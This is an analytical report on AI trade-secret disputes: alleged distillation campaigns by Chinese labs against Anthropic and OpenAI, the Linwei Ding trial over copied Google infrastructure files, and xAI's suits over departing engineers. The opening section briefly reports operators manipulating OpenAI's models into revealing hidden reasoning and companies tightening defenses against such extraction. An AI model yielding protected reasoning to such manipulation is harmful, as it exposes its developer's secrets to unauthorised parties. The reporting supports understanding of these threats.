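The accusations grew in September. US agencies including the National Security Agency named six Chinese companies in an advisory on September 8, and Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers. One campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That is about nine times the February total for all three companies. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated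 distillation attacks* that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that on September 30 OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI said the campaign's operators had manipulated its models into reproducing reasoning that it hides from customers, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

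In November, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found that Chinese organizations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Because the documents came from China, they support the general claim better than the American companies' own statements do, but they do not confirm every campaign that Anthropic and OpenAI describe.

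Neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) nevertheless concluded in a joint report on November 20 that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Part of that report is classified, so the public cannot see all the evidence.

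Chinese AI releases slowed after American companies tightened their defenses against distillation, but the delays do not show how much distillation mattered, because new US limits on overseas computing overlapped with those defenses. In October, Anthropic restricted customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, among other measures, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). By late November, both restrictions were delaying releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026). Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), but that forecast concerns chips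 rather than access to American models.

### Is distillation theft?

Anthropic calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that AI companies routinely distill their own models into cheaper ones. It complains that competitors distilled its models without permission and under false identities. Lichtenberg (2026) described the February accusations as part of a long-running debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

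US trade-secret law supports arguments on both sides. A company would struggle to claim that answers it sells to any paying customer are secret, and learning from a product's output resembles reverse engineering, which the law allows. Breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract, but not necessarily misappropriation. But the law counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, and opening accounts under false identities is misrepresentation. ClawBeat also mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys, which could involve crimes regardless of what the users did with the answers.

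OpenAI's complaint about hidden reasoning has a stronger basis in trade-secret law than a complaint about ordinary answers would, because OpenAI can argue that the reasoning is secret and that it protected the reasoning by hiding it. OpenAI would still have to prove that Moonshot was responsible.

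## The prosecution of Linwei Ding for copying Google's AI infrastructure files

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is better documented than most leaks of AI secrets because prosecutors had to prove it to a jury. Most other accounts come from unnamed sources or from companies accusing their rivals. Ding, a software engineer, copied files about the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models. During the same period, he secretly worked with one Chinese startup and started founding another. A court has confirmed the theft but rejected the claim that Ding meant to help China's government.

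### How Ding copied the files

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the fullest account. It consists of allegations, and the jury's verdict does not confirm every date in it. But the defense mostly disputed the files' value and Ding's intent, rather than whether he copied them.

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps GPUs run efficiently in its data centers. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about those data centers. On May 21, 2022, he began copying material from the documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop. He turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. According to the trial summaries in Law360's *USA v. Ding*, a Google security manager testified that the cutting and pasting removed information identifying Google as the author. The uploads continued until May 2, 2023,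 although the charges cover only June 1, 2022 to April 17, 2023.

About three weeks after the first upload, the head of the startup Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer. The offer was 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800) plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent nearly five months in China that winter and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to develop software for managing clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

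Zhisuan joined a startup program run by MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm, and gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of the company in return for funding. On November 24, 2023, Ding pitched Zhisuan at the program's Demo Day in Beijing. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026), by a reporter who attended the trial, calls the pitch the most important presentation of his life. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that Ding told investors he was one of only ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputers. Five days after the pitch, he sent colleagues a document that cited experience with Google's "ten-thousand-card" platform (a cluster of ten thousand chips) and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it."

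### How Google found out

On December 2, 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google detected this upload, though it had missed the earlier ones. On December 8, he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving Google. The same day, he signed a statement saying he had permanently deleted every copy of Google's information. He did not mention the more than 1,000 files in the first account.

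Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, and he resigned on December 26. The Department of Justice says he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which means he did so after swearing he had deleted everything.

Google discovered the main theft only because it learned, on about December 29, that Ding had pitched Zhisuan at Demo Day as its chief executive. It then cut off his network access, locked his laptop and searched the records of his activity, where it found the uploads of 2022 and 2023, the first of them nineteen months old. The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, the day before his flight, and arrested him in March.

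Google had many of the usual safeguards, including badge-controlled doors, two-factor login, confidentiality agreements, security training and a system that monitored and logged certain transfers of data. Several of them failed:

- The network logs recorded the uploads, but nobody connected them with a theft until Google had another reason to look. In the indictment, prosecutors wrote that the method of copying helped Ding avoid immediate detection.
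- Google treated a badge scan as evidence that an employee was in the building. On three days in December, another employee scanned Ding's badge in California while he was in China. Bloomberg Government identifies this person as his former intern.
- After the December upload, Google relied on Ding's signed statement and left his network access in place for three more weeks.

Google also had an alarm for employees who seemed to be in two places at once, for example when an employee's badge opened a door in California while their account connected from another country. If Ding was logging in from China on those days, the badge scans might have been expected to set it off. Prosecutors did not say in the indictment whether it went off.

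A search of Ding's past uploads on December 8 would have uncovered the earlier files three weeks sooner. Cutting off his access that day would not have recovered them, because they were already in an account he controlled.

According to Law360, an FBI agent told jurors that Ding had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice president he had listed as a business reference, and that he had voice-changing software on his computer.

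### What the files describe

Training a large model requires thousands of chips that divide the work and constantly exchange results. OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 for GPT-4. A company that buys the chips can still waste much of their capacity if the network is slow or the software handles failures badly. The files Ding took describe how Google built nearly every layer of such a system, from the internal design of a chip to the software that assigns work to whole buildings of them.

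For AI, Google uses GPUs that it buys and Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) that it designs. According to the indictment, a TPU has four main parts. The TensorCore does most of the calculation. The SparseCore, also called BarnaCore, speeds up sparse computation, in which the chip can skip most of the data because only a small part matters at any moment. The third part connects the chip to its high-bandwidth memory, since the chip can't calculate until its data arrives. The fourth links TPUs to one another.

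Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories:

| Category | What the files cover | Role in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Instruction sets and internal specifications of the TPU's four main parts | How the chip calculates and moves data |
| 2 | Design and performance of TPU chips, machines and systems | Combining many TPUs into one large computer |
| 3 | Design of the software that manages TPUs | Dividing work among TPUs and letting them communicate |
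| 4 | Google's custom GPU machines and systems | Housing and connecting the chips it buys |
| 5 | Design of the software that manages GPUs | Dividing work among GPUs and letting them communicate |
| 6 | A chip component for Google's SmartNIC | Moving data between servers quickly |
| 7 | Design of the SmartNIC's software | Running the high-speed network |

A SmartNIC is a network card that takes over networking tasks from a server's main processor. The network matters because AI chips can sit idle while they exchange data. Suppose each training step takes ten seconds of calculation, followed by five seconds in which the chips exchange results. If the two cannot overlap, the chips are idle a third of the time, and a cluster of 10,000 chips does the work of about 6,700. A better network that cuts the exchange to one second raises that to about 9,100 without adding chips.

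The management software matters for a similar reason. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 has more than five failures a day. Unless the software can replace the failed chip and resume quickly, the other 9,999 may sit idle. In Google's data centers, a program called the Cluster Management System assigns tasks to machines and sets their order. Zhisuan planned to build a product of this type.

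The Department of Justice's original *Indictment* (2024) was more specific about the chips. It listed designs for version 4 of the TPU, which Google was already using, and version 6, which Google did not announce until May 2024, a year after Ding's uploads ended. With the version 6 files, a competitor would have learned what Google was planning as well as what it had built. Reuters reported that some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, which also design their own chips, and to make Google less dependent on NVIDIA.

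The files could have lowered the cost of training any model, and this kind of infrastructure knowledge probably stays useful longer than a single model's specifications. But none of the seven categories covers a model's weights, training data or training methods, so the files would not have helped anyone choose a mixture-of-experts design or score attempts in reinforcement learning.

### How many files, pages and secrets

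Published figures for what Ding took range from 15 secrets to 14,000 pages, mostly because they count different things. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gives the totals the government presented in court. MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial in US trade secret case* (2026) quotes a defense motion on how many of the alleged secrets the jury accepted.

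| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in Ding's first account | The 2024 indictment |
| More than 1,000 files | The same | The 2025 indictment |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything he transferred in 2022 and 2023 | The government, in Courthouse News |
| More than 2,000 pages | Confidential information containing trade secrets | Department of Justice, after the verdict |
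| 105 documents | Documents that the government said contained trade secrets | The government, in Courthouse News |
| 112 secrets | Alleged secrets that the jury considered | The defense, in MLex |
| 15 secrets | Those the jury found proved | The same motion, by subtraction |

The file counts are consistent, since 1,255 is both "more than 500" and "more than 1,000." Investigators had probably reviewed more of the material by 2025. Bloomberg Government's report on the opening statements gives "14,000 files," which is almost certainly a mistake for 14,000 pages. The 2,000 pages are probably the total length of the 105 documents, which would average about 19 pages each, compared with 11 for all the files Ding took.

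It is less clear how prosecutors counted 112 secrets from 105 documents. The difference of seven matches the number of categories, so they may have counted each category as a secret in addition to the individual documents. They may also have listed some documents twice.

According to the defense motion, the jury found that the government had failed to prove 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets, or 87% of them. The jury could still convict on every count, presumably because each count covered a whole category and needed only one proven secret. The figure of 97 comes from one party, but the judge had the form on which the jurors marked their findings, so the defense had little room to misstate it. Ding took thousands of pages of confidential material, but only a small part of it met the legal test, so "thousands of pages of trade secrets" is a poor description of what the court confirmed.

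### The defense

The 2024 indictment charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced it with one that had seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of trade secret he allegedly stole. The trial opened in San Francisco on January 12, 2026, before District Judge Vince Chhabria.

Ding's lawyers argued that prosecutors were turning Google's workplace rules into criminal law. Lora Krsulich told the jury, "You can be a bad employee," and added, "That is not a crime." This was a fair point about some of the evidence, but not about the copying itself. Google's employment agreement prohibits outside work that competes with the company, but an engineer who breaks that promise, or has a colleague scan his badge, does not steal a trade secret by doing so.

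The lawyers therefore argued mainly that the documents were not trade secrets. They made three arguments, each disputing that the documents met one part of the legal definition.

The defense first argued that the information was not secret because Google had published much of the technology in patents. But a patent makes public only what it describes, and a company can patent the general idea of a chip while keeping its detailed specifications secret. The argument was probably stronger for some documents than for others.

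Ding's lawyers also said Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect the files. More than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents, and some of the documents had no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). One document marked "Confidential" was a picture of a cartoon. "No one seemed to know what the system was," said Ding's lead lawyer, Grant Fondo. This seems inconsistent with the indictment, in which prosecutors wrote that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose work related to them. The jury did not have to explain its findings, but broad access to many of the files could be one reason it rejected most of the alleged secrets.

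The third argument concerned value. Krsulich compared the files to a single piece of a complex puzzle and said the value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on infrastructure. A defense expert testified that the documents would not let anyone replicate Google's technology and were worth little to competitors. Prosecutors called an MIT computer scientist, who said the technology was extremely valuable. Prosecutors also told the jury that Ding could "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years to develop.

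Krsulich was right that a startup could not rebuild Google's data centers from PDFs. But even if the files were nearly useless to Zhisuan, they could still be valuable trade secrets, because Amazon and Microsoft already had the billions of dollars needed to build such data centers.

The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on January 29 after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jurors spent less than two minutes per alleged secret on average, so their findings on individual documents are not a detailed technical assessment. Judge Chhabria let Ding remain free until sentencing.

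### The acquittal on economic espionage

Chhabria had doubted the espionage counts since before the trial. In June 2025 he refused to dismiss them but wrote that the idea that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself "seems dubious," Law360 reported.

The economic espionage charges were difficult to prove because the thief must have a foreign government's benefit in mind at the time of the theft. Ding uploaded the files between May 2022 and spring 2023, but the evidence about China's government came from later in 2023. In November, he circulated a presentation that cited national policies promoting AI. In December, he applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, writing that his product would help bring China's computing infrastructure "on par with the international level." An internal Zhisuan memo from the same month listed government agencies and universities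 among the company's intended customers.

Ding's downloads to his own computer did take place in December 2023, so prosecutors tried to argue that they were the theft. At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria said he did not see how "moving the stuff he already stole to a different medium" could be a new theft. In June he added that prosecutors had never presented the downloads to the jury as a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors replied that the uploads and downloads were parts of one continuing crime, and that jurors could infer from Ding's later conduct what he had planned all along. Chhabria called that inference "too great a leap."

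He first rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. On June 29 he upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026).

On August 20 the judge acquitted Ding of all seven economic espionage counts. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the Chinese government, or that Ding had intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government," according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, quotes the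 judge as calling the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the US government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime.

Timing is the stronger of the ruling's two grounds, because an intention that Ding formed in the autumn cannot make his uploads of the previous spring into espionage. The ground based on his wish to make money from a government is weaker. Someone who plans to sell a state university a computing system based on stolen designs presumably knows that the university will benefit, so prosecutors could argue that the statute covers a person who has both that knowledge and a profit motive.

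Ding's incompetence also helped his defense. The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) likewise identifies timing and ineptitude as weaknesses in the government's proof. If Ding was improvising from month to month, he is less likely to have planned from the start to serve the Chinese government.

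### Sentence and appeal

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports a $2,500 fine and restitution of nearly $190,000. *США запровадили санкції проти п’яти китайських компаній через викрадення ШІ-технологій Google* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, cites the South China Morning Post and gives the same prison term but puts restitution at about $198,000, possibly because of two swapped digits.

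The sentence is light compared with the ten-year maximum for each theft count. The restitution is also far less than Google spent developing the technology, although Google still has it.

Ding's theft convictions stand for now, but he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The government can also appeal when a judge acquits someone a jury has convicted, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* noted, but it would have to show that a reasonable jury could have found the missing intent.

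### The sanctions of October 2026

On October 19, seven weeks after the sentencing, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding: Zhisuan, the MiraclePlus management company, two of its investment funds and a related partnership. Ding himself was not among those sanctioned.

The department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. The government first used it in February 2026, against the Russian Sergey Zelenyuk and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

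Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces the Treasury's listing for one of the funds. The listing blocks all of the fund's property under US jurisdiction and prohibits transactions with the fund, except for imports of goods. This contradicts China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), which calls the sanctions on this list "non-blocking." EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that certain transactions needed to wind down existing business may continue until January 19, 2027. The sanctions probably do the most harm to MiraclePlus, which invests in many startups, rather than to Zhisuan.

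The acquittal did not prevent the sanctions, because the sanctions law has a different test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023) explains that the law covers foreign persons who knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets. A theft can qualify if it is reasonably likely to result in a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or the economy, even if nobody intended to help a foreign government. The president makes the finding, without a jury or proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

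MiraclePlus provided seed money to Zhisuan and received a stake, so it had a financial interest in a company that was selling Ding's knowledge of Google's systems. Prosecutors did not allege in the indictment that MiraclePlus knew Ding had taken documents, and any such knowledge is at most an allegation by the US government. Ding openly advertised his experience at Google, which an investor could have taken for ordinary expertise.

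The government's account of Ding has changed less than the court's. After the verdict, an FBI official said in the Department of Justice announcement that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government," and prosecutors said the evidence showed that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by that government. The judge has since found the evidence of such an intent insufficient. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) quotes the State Department's October statement that theft of trade secrets is a serious threat to national security, and describes Ding only as convicted of stealing technology. But according to China Money Network's summary of a report by Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, Voice of America was still describing Ding as convicted of economic espionage, which was true in January but had been out of date for two months.

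Beijing expressed strong opposition to the sanctions, ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported.

### Did anyone build anything with the files?

No public evidence shows that anyone used the files. Fondo, a defense lawyer for Ding, told the jury that Ding had not used them, passed them on or offered them for sale. Prosecutors responded mainly by addressing what Ding planned to do. They did not have to prove that he used the secrets.

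The timing of the uploads comes closest to evidence that Ding used the files. Prosecutors told the jury that when potential investors in China asked for more technical detail, Ding uploaded more Google documents. If so, he may have used the files to prepare his answers and presentations, which would be a commercial use, but a much more limited one than building a supercomputer.

Ding also had far too little time to finance and build a cluster of ten thousand chips. He signed the funding agreement with MiraclePlus on November 20, 2023, and the FBI seized his devices less than seven weeks later.

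The TPU designs would probably have been the least useful files to Zhisuan, because making an advanced chip requires a large engineering team and a willing manufacturer, which US export controls make especially hard for a Chinese company to find. The designs for GPU systems and management software were closer to Zhisuan's planned product, and many Chinese companies already owned GPUs. According to InternetUA, managing thousands of chips efficiently remains a key challenge for Chinese developers because export limits prevent them from getting the best chips. But Google's software designs depend on Google's other systems, so an engineer would have had to adapt the ideas rather than copy the programs.

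Somebody else could have seen the files. They were in Ding's personal cloud account for 19 months before Google found out, and he spent about five of those months in China. The FBI searched both of his accounts in January 2024, but published reports on the trial describe no transfer to another person or company.

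## Civil suits over departing engineers: xAI, OpenAI and Apple

Ding started a competing company in Shanghai while he still worked for Google. More often, an AI engineer with valuable knowledge quits and joins a competitor in the same state, which is usually legal. In 2025 and 2026, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok) and Apple both sued over employees who had left for OpenAI. xAI lost its case against OpenAI, but its separate suit against one engineer was still open in June 2026. Apple's case is undecided.

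### Why companies in California sue over trade secrets

Many US states let employers require engineers to agree not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving, but California does not permit these non-compete agreements. The trade-secret lawyer Tishler (2026) explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* that California courts also reject inevitable disclosure, the doctrine that someone in a similar new job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. A California court reasoned in 2002 that the doctrine would in effect turn ordinary employment agreements into non-competes. Another held in 2010 that possessing a trade secret without using it is not misappropriation.

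The former employer can still sue the engineer for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but the new employer never signed that agreement. Other state-law claims against the new employer are also difficult. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) argues that California's trade-secret statute displaces any claim of unfair competition or interference based on the same facts. A company seeking damages or a court order against a rival must therefore rely mainly on trade-secret law.

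A suit can also discourage other employees from leaving, even if the company that filed it loses. OpenAI has accused both xAI and Apple of suing for this reason. xAI says it is protecting technology that cost billions of dollars to develop, and a company could have both motives.

### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on August 28, 2025. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li had joined in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped develop and train Grok and had access to every part of the company's technology. The two complaints and OpenAI's replies give the following sequence, most of which is only alleged:

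| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 13 | Li gives OpenAI a presentation in a job interview, according to xAI; OpenAI says this never happened |
| July 24 | An OpenAI recruiter tells Li through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, that she is sending him a link |
| July 25 | Li receives the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares, and copies xAI files to storage he controls |
| July 28 | Li resigns, having accepted a job at OpenAI |
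| August 1 | Li signs a statement that he has returned all of xAI's documents |
| August 11 | xAI discovers the copying and demands the files back; Li changes the password of the account that holds them |
| August 14 and 15 | Li, with a lawyer present, admits taking the files and trying to hide it, both orally and in a handwritten statement |
| August 18 | Li agrees to let investigators search his devices and accounts, but does not supply the new password |

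xAI discovered the copying after 17 days, during a routine review of logs from software that detects such transfers. Google had similar logs and took 19 months to find Ding's first upload. But by the time xAI noticed, Li had been gone for ten days. His lawyers told xAI that he did not remember the password he had changed a week earlier.

xAI described what Li took only as "cutting-edge AI technologies with features superior to those offered by ChatGPT." It was more specific in its later suit against OpenAI, where it said that he had uploaded its entire source code base. If so, this would be one of the most technical leaks on record. The code that trains a model normally shows its architecture and how its developers score attempts in reinforcement learning, though a code base does not usually include the model's weights.

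The complaint says the material could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of engineering, but does not identify any techniques. A company has good reason to keep such details out of a public filing, though outsiders cannot check the estimate without them.

In September, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco issued a temporary restraining order. Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reported that the order barred Li from any role at OpenAI involving generative AI. Tishler describes a broader order, which barred him from any role there until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer.

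Lin's order seems consistent with the federal ban on injunctions based only on what a person knows, because xAI relied on copied files and alleged admissions, and the restriction would end once the files were gone. For Li, though, the order worked much like a non-compete agreement.

The FBI has also investigated, and Tishler, quoted by her law firm, Beck Reed Riden, says this puts Li in a difficult position. Prosecutors can use any answers he gives xAI in the civil case, but if he stays silent, xAI can ask the court to infer that the answers would have hurt him.

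Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Li has denied wrongdoing and that xAI's suit against him was still pending in June 2026. It mentions no criminal charge. Li's denial is hard to reconcile with the handwritten statement that xAI describes. xAI says he admitted to misappropriation, not just to copying files, which he could have admitted while denying that they were trade secrets. The theft remains an allegation until a court rules on it.

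### Eight employees and one defendant

In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI employees to obtain xAI's secrets, including source code and knowledge of how xAI builds and runs data centers. The case eventually concerned eight people who had left xAI that summer. xAI did not name any of them as defendants in this suit, so it had to show that OpenAI itself was liable.

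The table draws mainly on Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026), which describes seven of the eight people. The eighth is probably a senior finance executive whom OpenAI discusses in its filings.

| Employee | What xAI alleged | Gap in the case against OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xuechen Li | Uploaded the entire source code base to a personal account | Never worked at OpenAI |
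| Jimmy Fraiture, engineer | Copied source code and other files to a personal device | Deleted the code before starting at OpenAI |
| Finance executive | Knew about xAI's data centers and took a related job at OpenAI | xAI did not say he took anything |
| Two others | Kept work chats and later shared them | The recipient was an unidentified third party |
| One other | Tried to open an xAI document on data-center optimization after joining OpenAI | The attempt failed |
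| Two others | Left for OpenAI | xAI did not say they took anything |

One of the copied files was a recording of a meeting in which Musk discussed the company's plans, products and contracts. Like most of the leaked memos from OpenAI and Meta, the recording would interest a competitor's managers more than its engineers.

The data-center claim was vague. xAI said the finance executive had called its data-center operations the company's "secret sauce." OpenAI replied that he meant the data-center team, and that a company can't own its employees as a trade secret. He had worked at xAI for only three months. In its answer to the suit, OpenAI (2025) said he had no contact with OpenAI until several weeks after he left xAI, and that he quit because he refused to take part in unlawful activity there. The accusation of unlawful activity comes from an arbitration claim he filed against xAI.

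### The argument that OpenAI encouraged the copying

xAI's best evidence was the timing. Li and Fraiture both talked to the same OpenAI recruiter through Signal, and both allegedly copied source code at around the time of those conversations. In Li's case, the recruiter's message about the link came one day before the copying. xAI suggested that the link led to a cloud storage location and that OpenAI rewarded Li with a job.

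The order of events in Li's case makes this suspicion more reasonable than OpenAI suggested in its filings. OpenAI wrote that Li allegedly copied the code after accepting its offer, which would leave OpenAI with less to bargain with. But it also wrote that the recruiter sent him the offer a few days after the July 24 message. If Li copied the files on July 25, he probably did not yet have an offer and could have believed that the files would help him get one.

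That would still be stronger evidence about Li's conduct than about OpenAI's. OpenAI's explanation of the link is also fairly convincing. The company says the link led to a standard recruiting portal with documents about pay and benefits, and that Li could not upload anything to it. OpenAI reproduced the emails in its answer and noted that xAI, which had access to Li's email, could read them too. xAI itself alleged that the code went to Li's personal account, not to the location the recruiter had linked to.

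The timing also has an innocent explanation. An engineer about to change jobs will be talking to recruiters and running out of time to copy files from the old employer, so the conversations and the copying would coincide even if no recruiter ever mentioned files. The use of Signal adds little evidence, especially since OpenAI says xAI has its own employees discuss work in personal messaging apps on their own devices.

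xAI thought OpenAI's large pay packages might have been rewards for stolen information. OpenAI pointed out that xAI had also offered Li and Fraiture millions of dollars in cash and stock. To show that OpenAI was paying for secrets, xAI would have needed evidence that OpenAI offered the two engineers more than they were worth without the secrets.

OpenAI also said that it makes new employees promise not to bring in other companies' confidential information. Before the suit, OpenAI asked xAI what information was missing so it could check whether any had reached OpenAI's systems, but xAI did not respond. xAI also recruits from competitors, and its founders include people who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

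### The February ruling

On February 24, 2026, Lin dismissed the case without deciding whether xAI's allegations were true, and allowed xAI to file a new version. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they make the defendant's liability plausible, rather than merely possible. If they don't, the case ends before the plaintiff can demand the defendant's documents.

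xAI had three ways to make OpenAI liable:

- *OpenAI acquired or used the secrets.* This is the most direct form of misappropriation. xAI did not say that OpenAI had received the code or put it into any of its systems.
- *OpenAI induced the theft.* Lin found that the Signal messages, the downloads and the group of departures were not enough to support this inference.
- *OpenAI was responsible for its employees.* A company can be liable for what employees do in the course of their work. But Li never started, and Fraiture had deleted the code before September 2, his first day at OpenAI. The person who looked for the data-center document did not get it.

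xAI therefore failed on misappropriation itself. Lin did not need to decide whether the code met the definition of a trade secret. She wrote that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of its former employees, but that "allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" were missing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as saying that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI." She also worried about the effect on hiring. If a company were liable for whatever a recruit had done at a previous job, even without using the information, it would face a lawsuit each time a new employee turned out to have taken files.

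xAI's own success against Li had weakened this case. As Tishler points out, the restraining order kept Li out of OpenAI, so xAI could no longer argue that OpenAI was using what he had taken. She thinks xAI probably needed the order anyway. If Li really had the whole code base, keeping it away from a competitor was worth more than a better chance of winning damages later.

The result was unsurprising given earlier California cases. In Apple's suit against the chip startup Rivos, a judge in the same court found in 2023 that a former employee's mere possession of Apple's information did not suggest that he had used it at Rivos. OpenAI also cited a case in which an employee had allegedly met repeatedly with a competitor's chief executive and downloaded thousands of files before joining. The judge dismissed the claims against the competitor because nothing suggested that the employee had used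 the files there.

### The June ruling

xAI asked for six months to investigate before it filed again. Lin refused, saying it should have investigated sufficiently before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI filed its new complaint in March.

This version focused on the presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI wanted secrets behind Grok 4, the model xAI released in July 2025, because OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training, both of which Li understood. xAI also alleged that OpenAI knew its next ChatGPT update "could not compete" with Grok 4 on complex reasoning.

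This theory was better than the one Lin had rejected because it included a motive for OpenAI, a research field in which small details matter, and a way for the information to reach OpenAI, where people would have heard the presentation. A researcher could reveal something valuable in a presentation without copying a file, for example by explaining which scoring method had failed.

Lin dismissed it anyway on June 15, this time for lack of a wrongful act by OpenAI. If Li had revealed a secret in his presentation, OpenAI would be liable only if it had induced him to, or if it knew or should have known that he was revealing a secret he had no right to share. xAI failed on both points.

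On inducement, Lin wrote that xAI was treating a question about a candidate's work experience as encouragement to reveal trade secrets. Lin called "merely asking" Li to discuss his previous work "a routine part of the hiring process," according to MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) adds that xAI also objected to OpenAI's efforts to find out where Li would fit best, which Lin considered just as ordinary.

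Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. OpenAI had raised this problem the previous October, noting that the original complaint did not describe the presentation's contents or identify anyone who had seen it.

This second point is more debatable than the first. A reinforcement learning expert who hears a competitor's engineer describe how a model released that same month was trained would probably recognize unpublished details as confidential. But xAI would first have to identify such a detail, and much of what a candidate says in an interview is public or reflects general skill. OpenAI also maintained that the July 13 presentation never took place, but Lin did not have to resolve that dispute.

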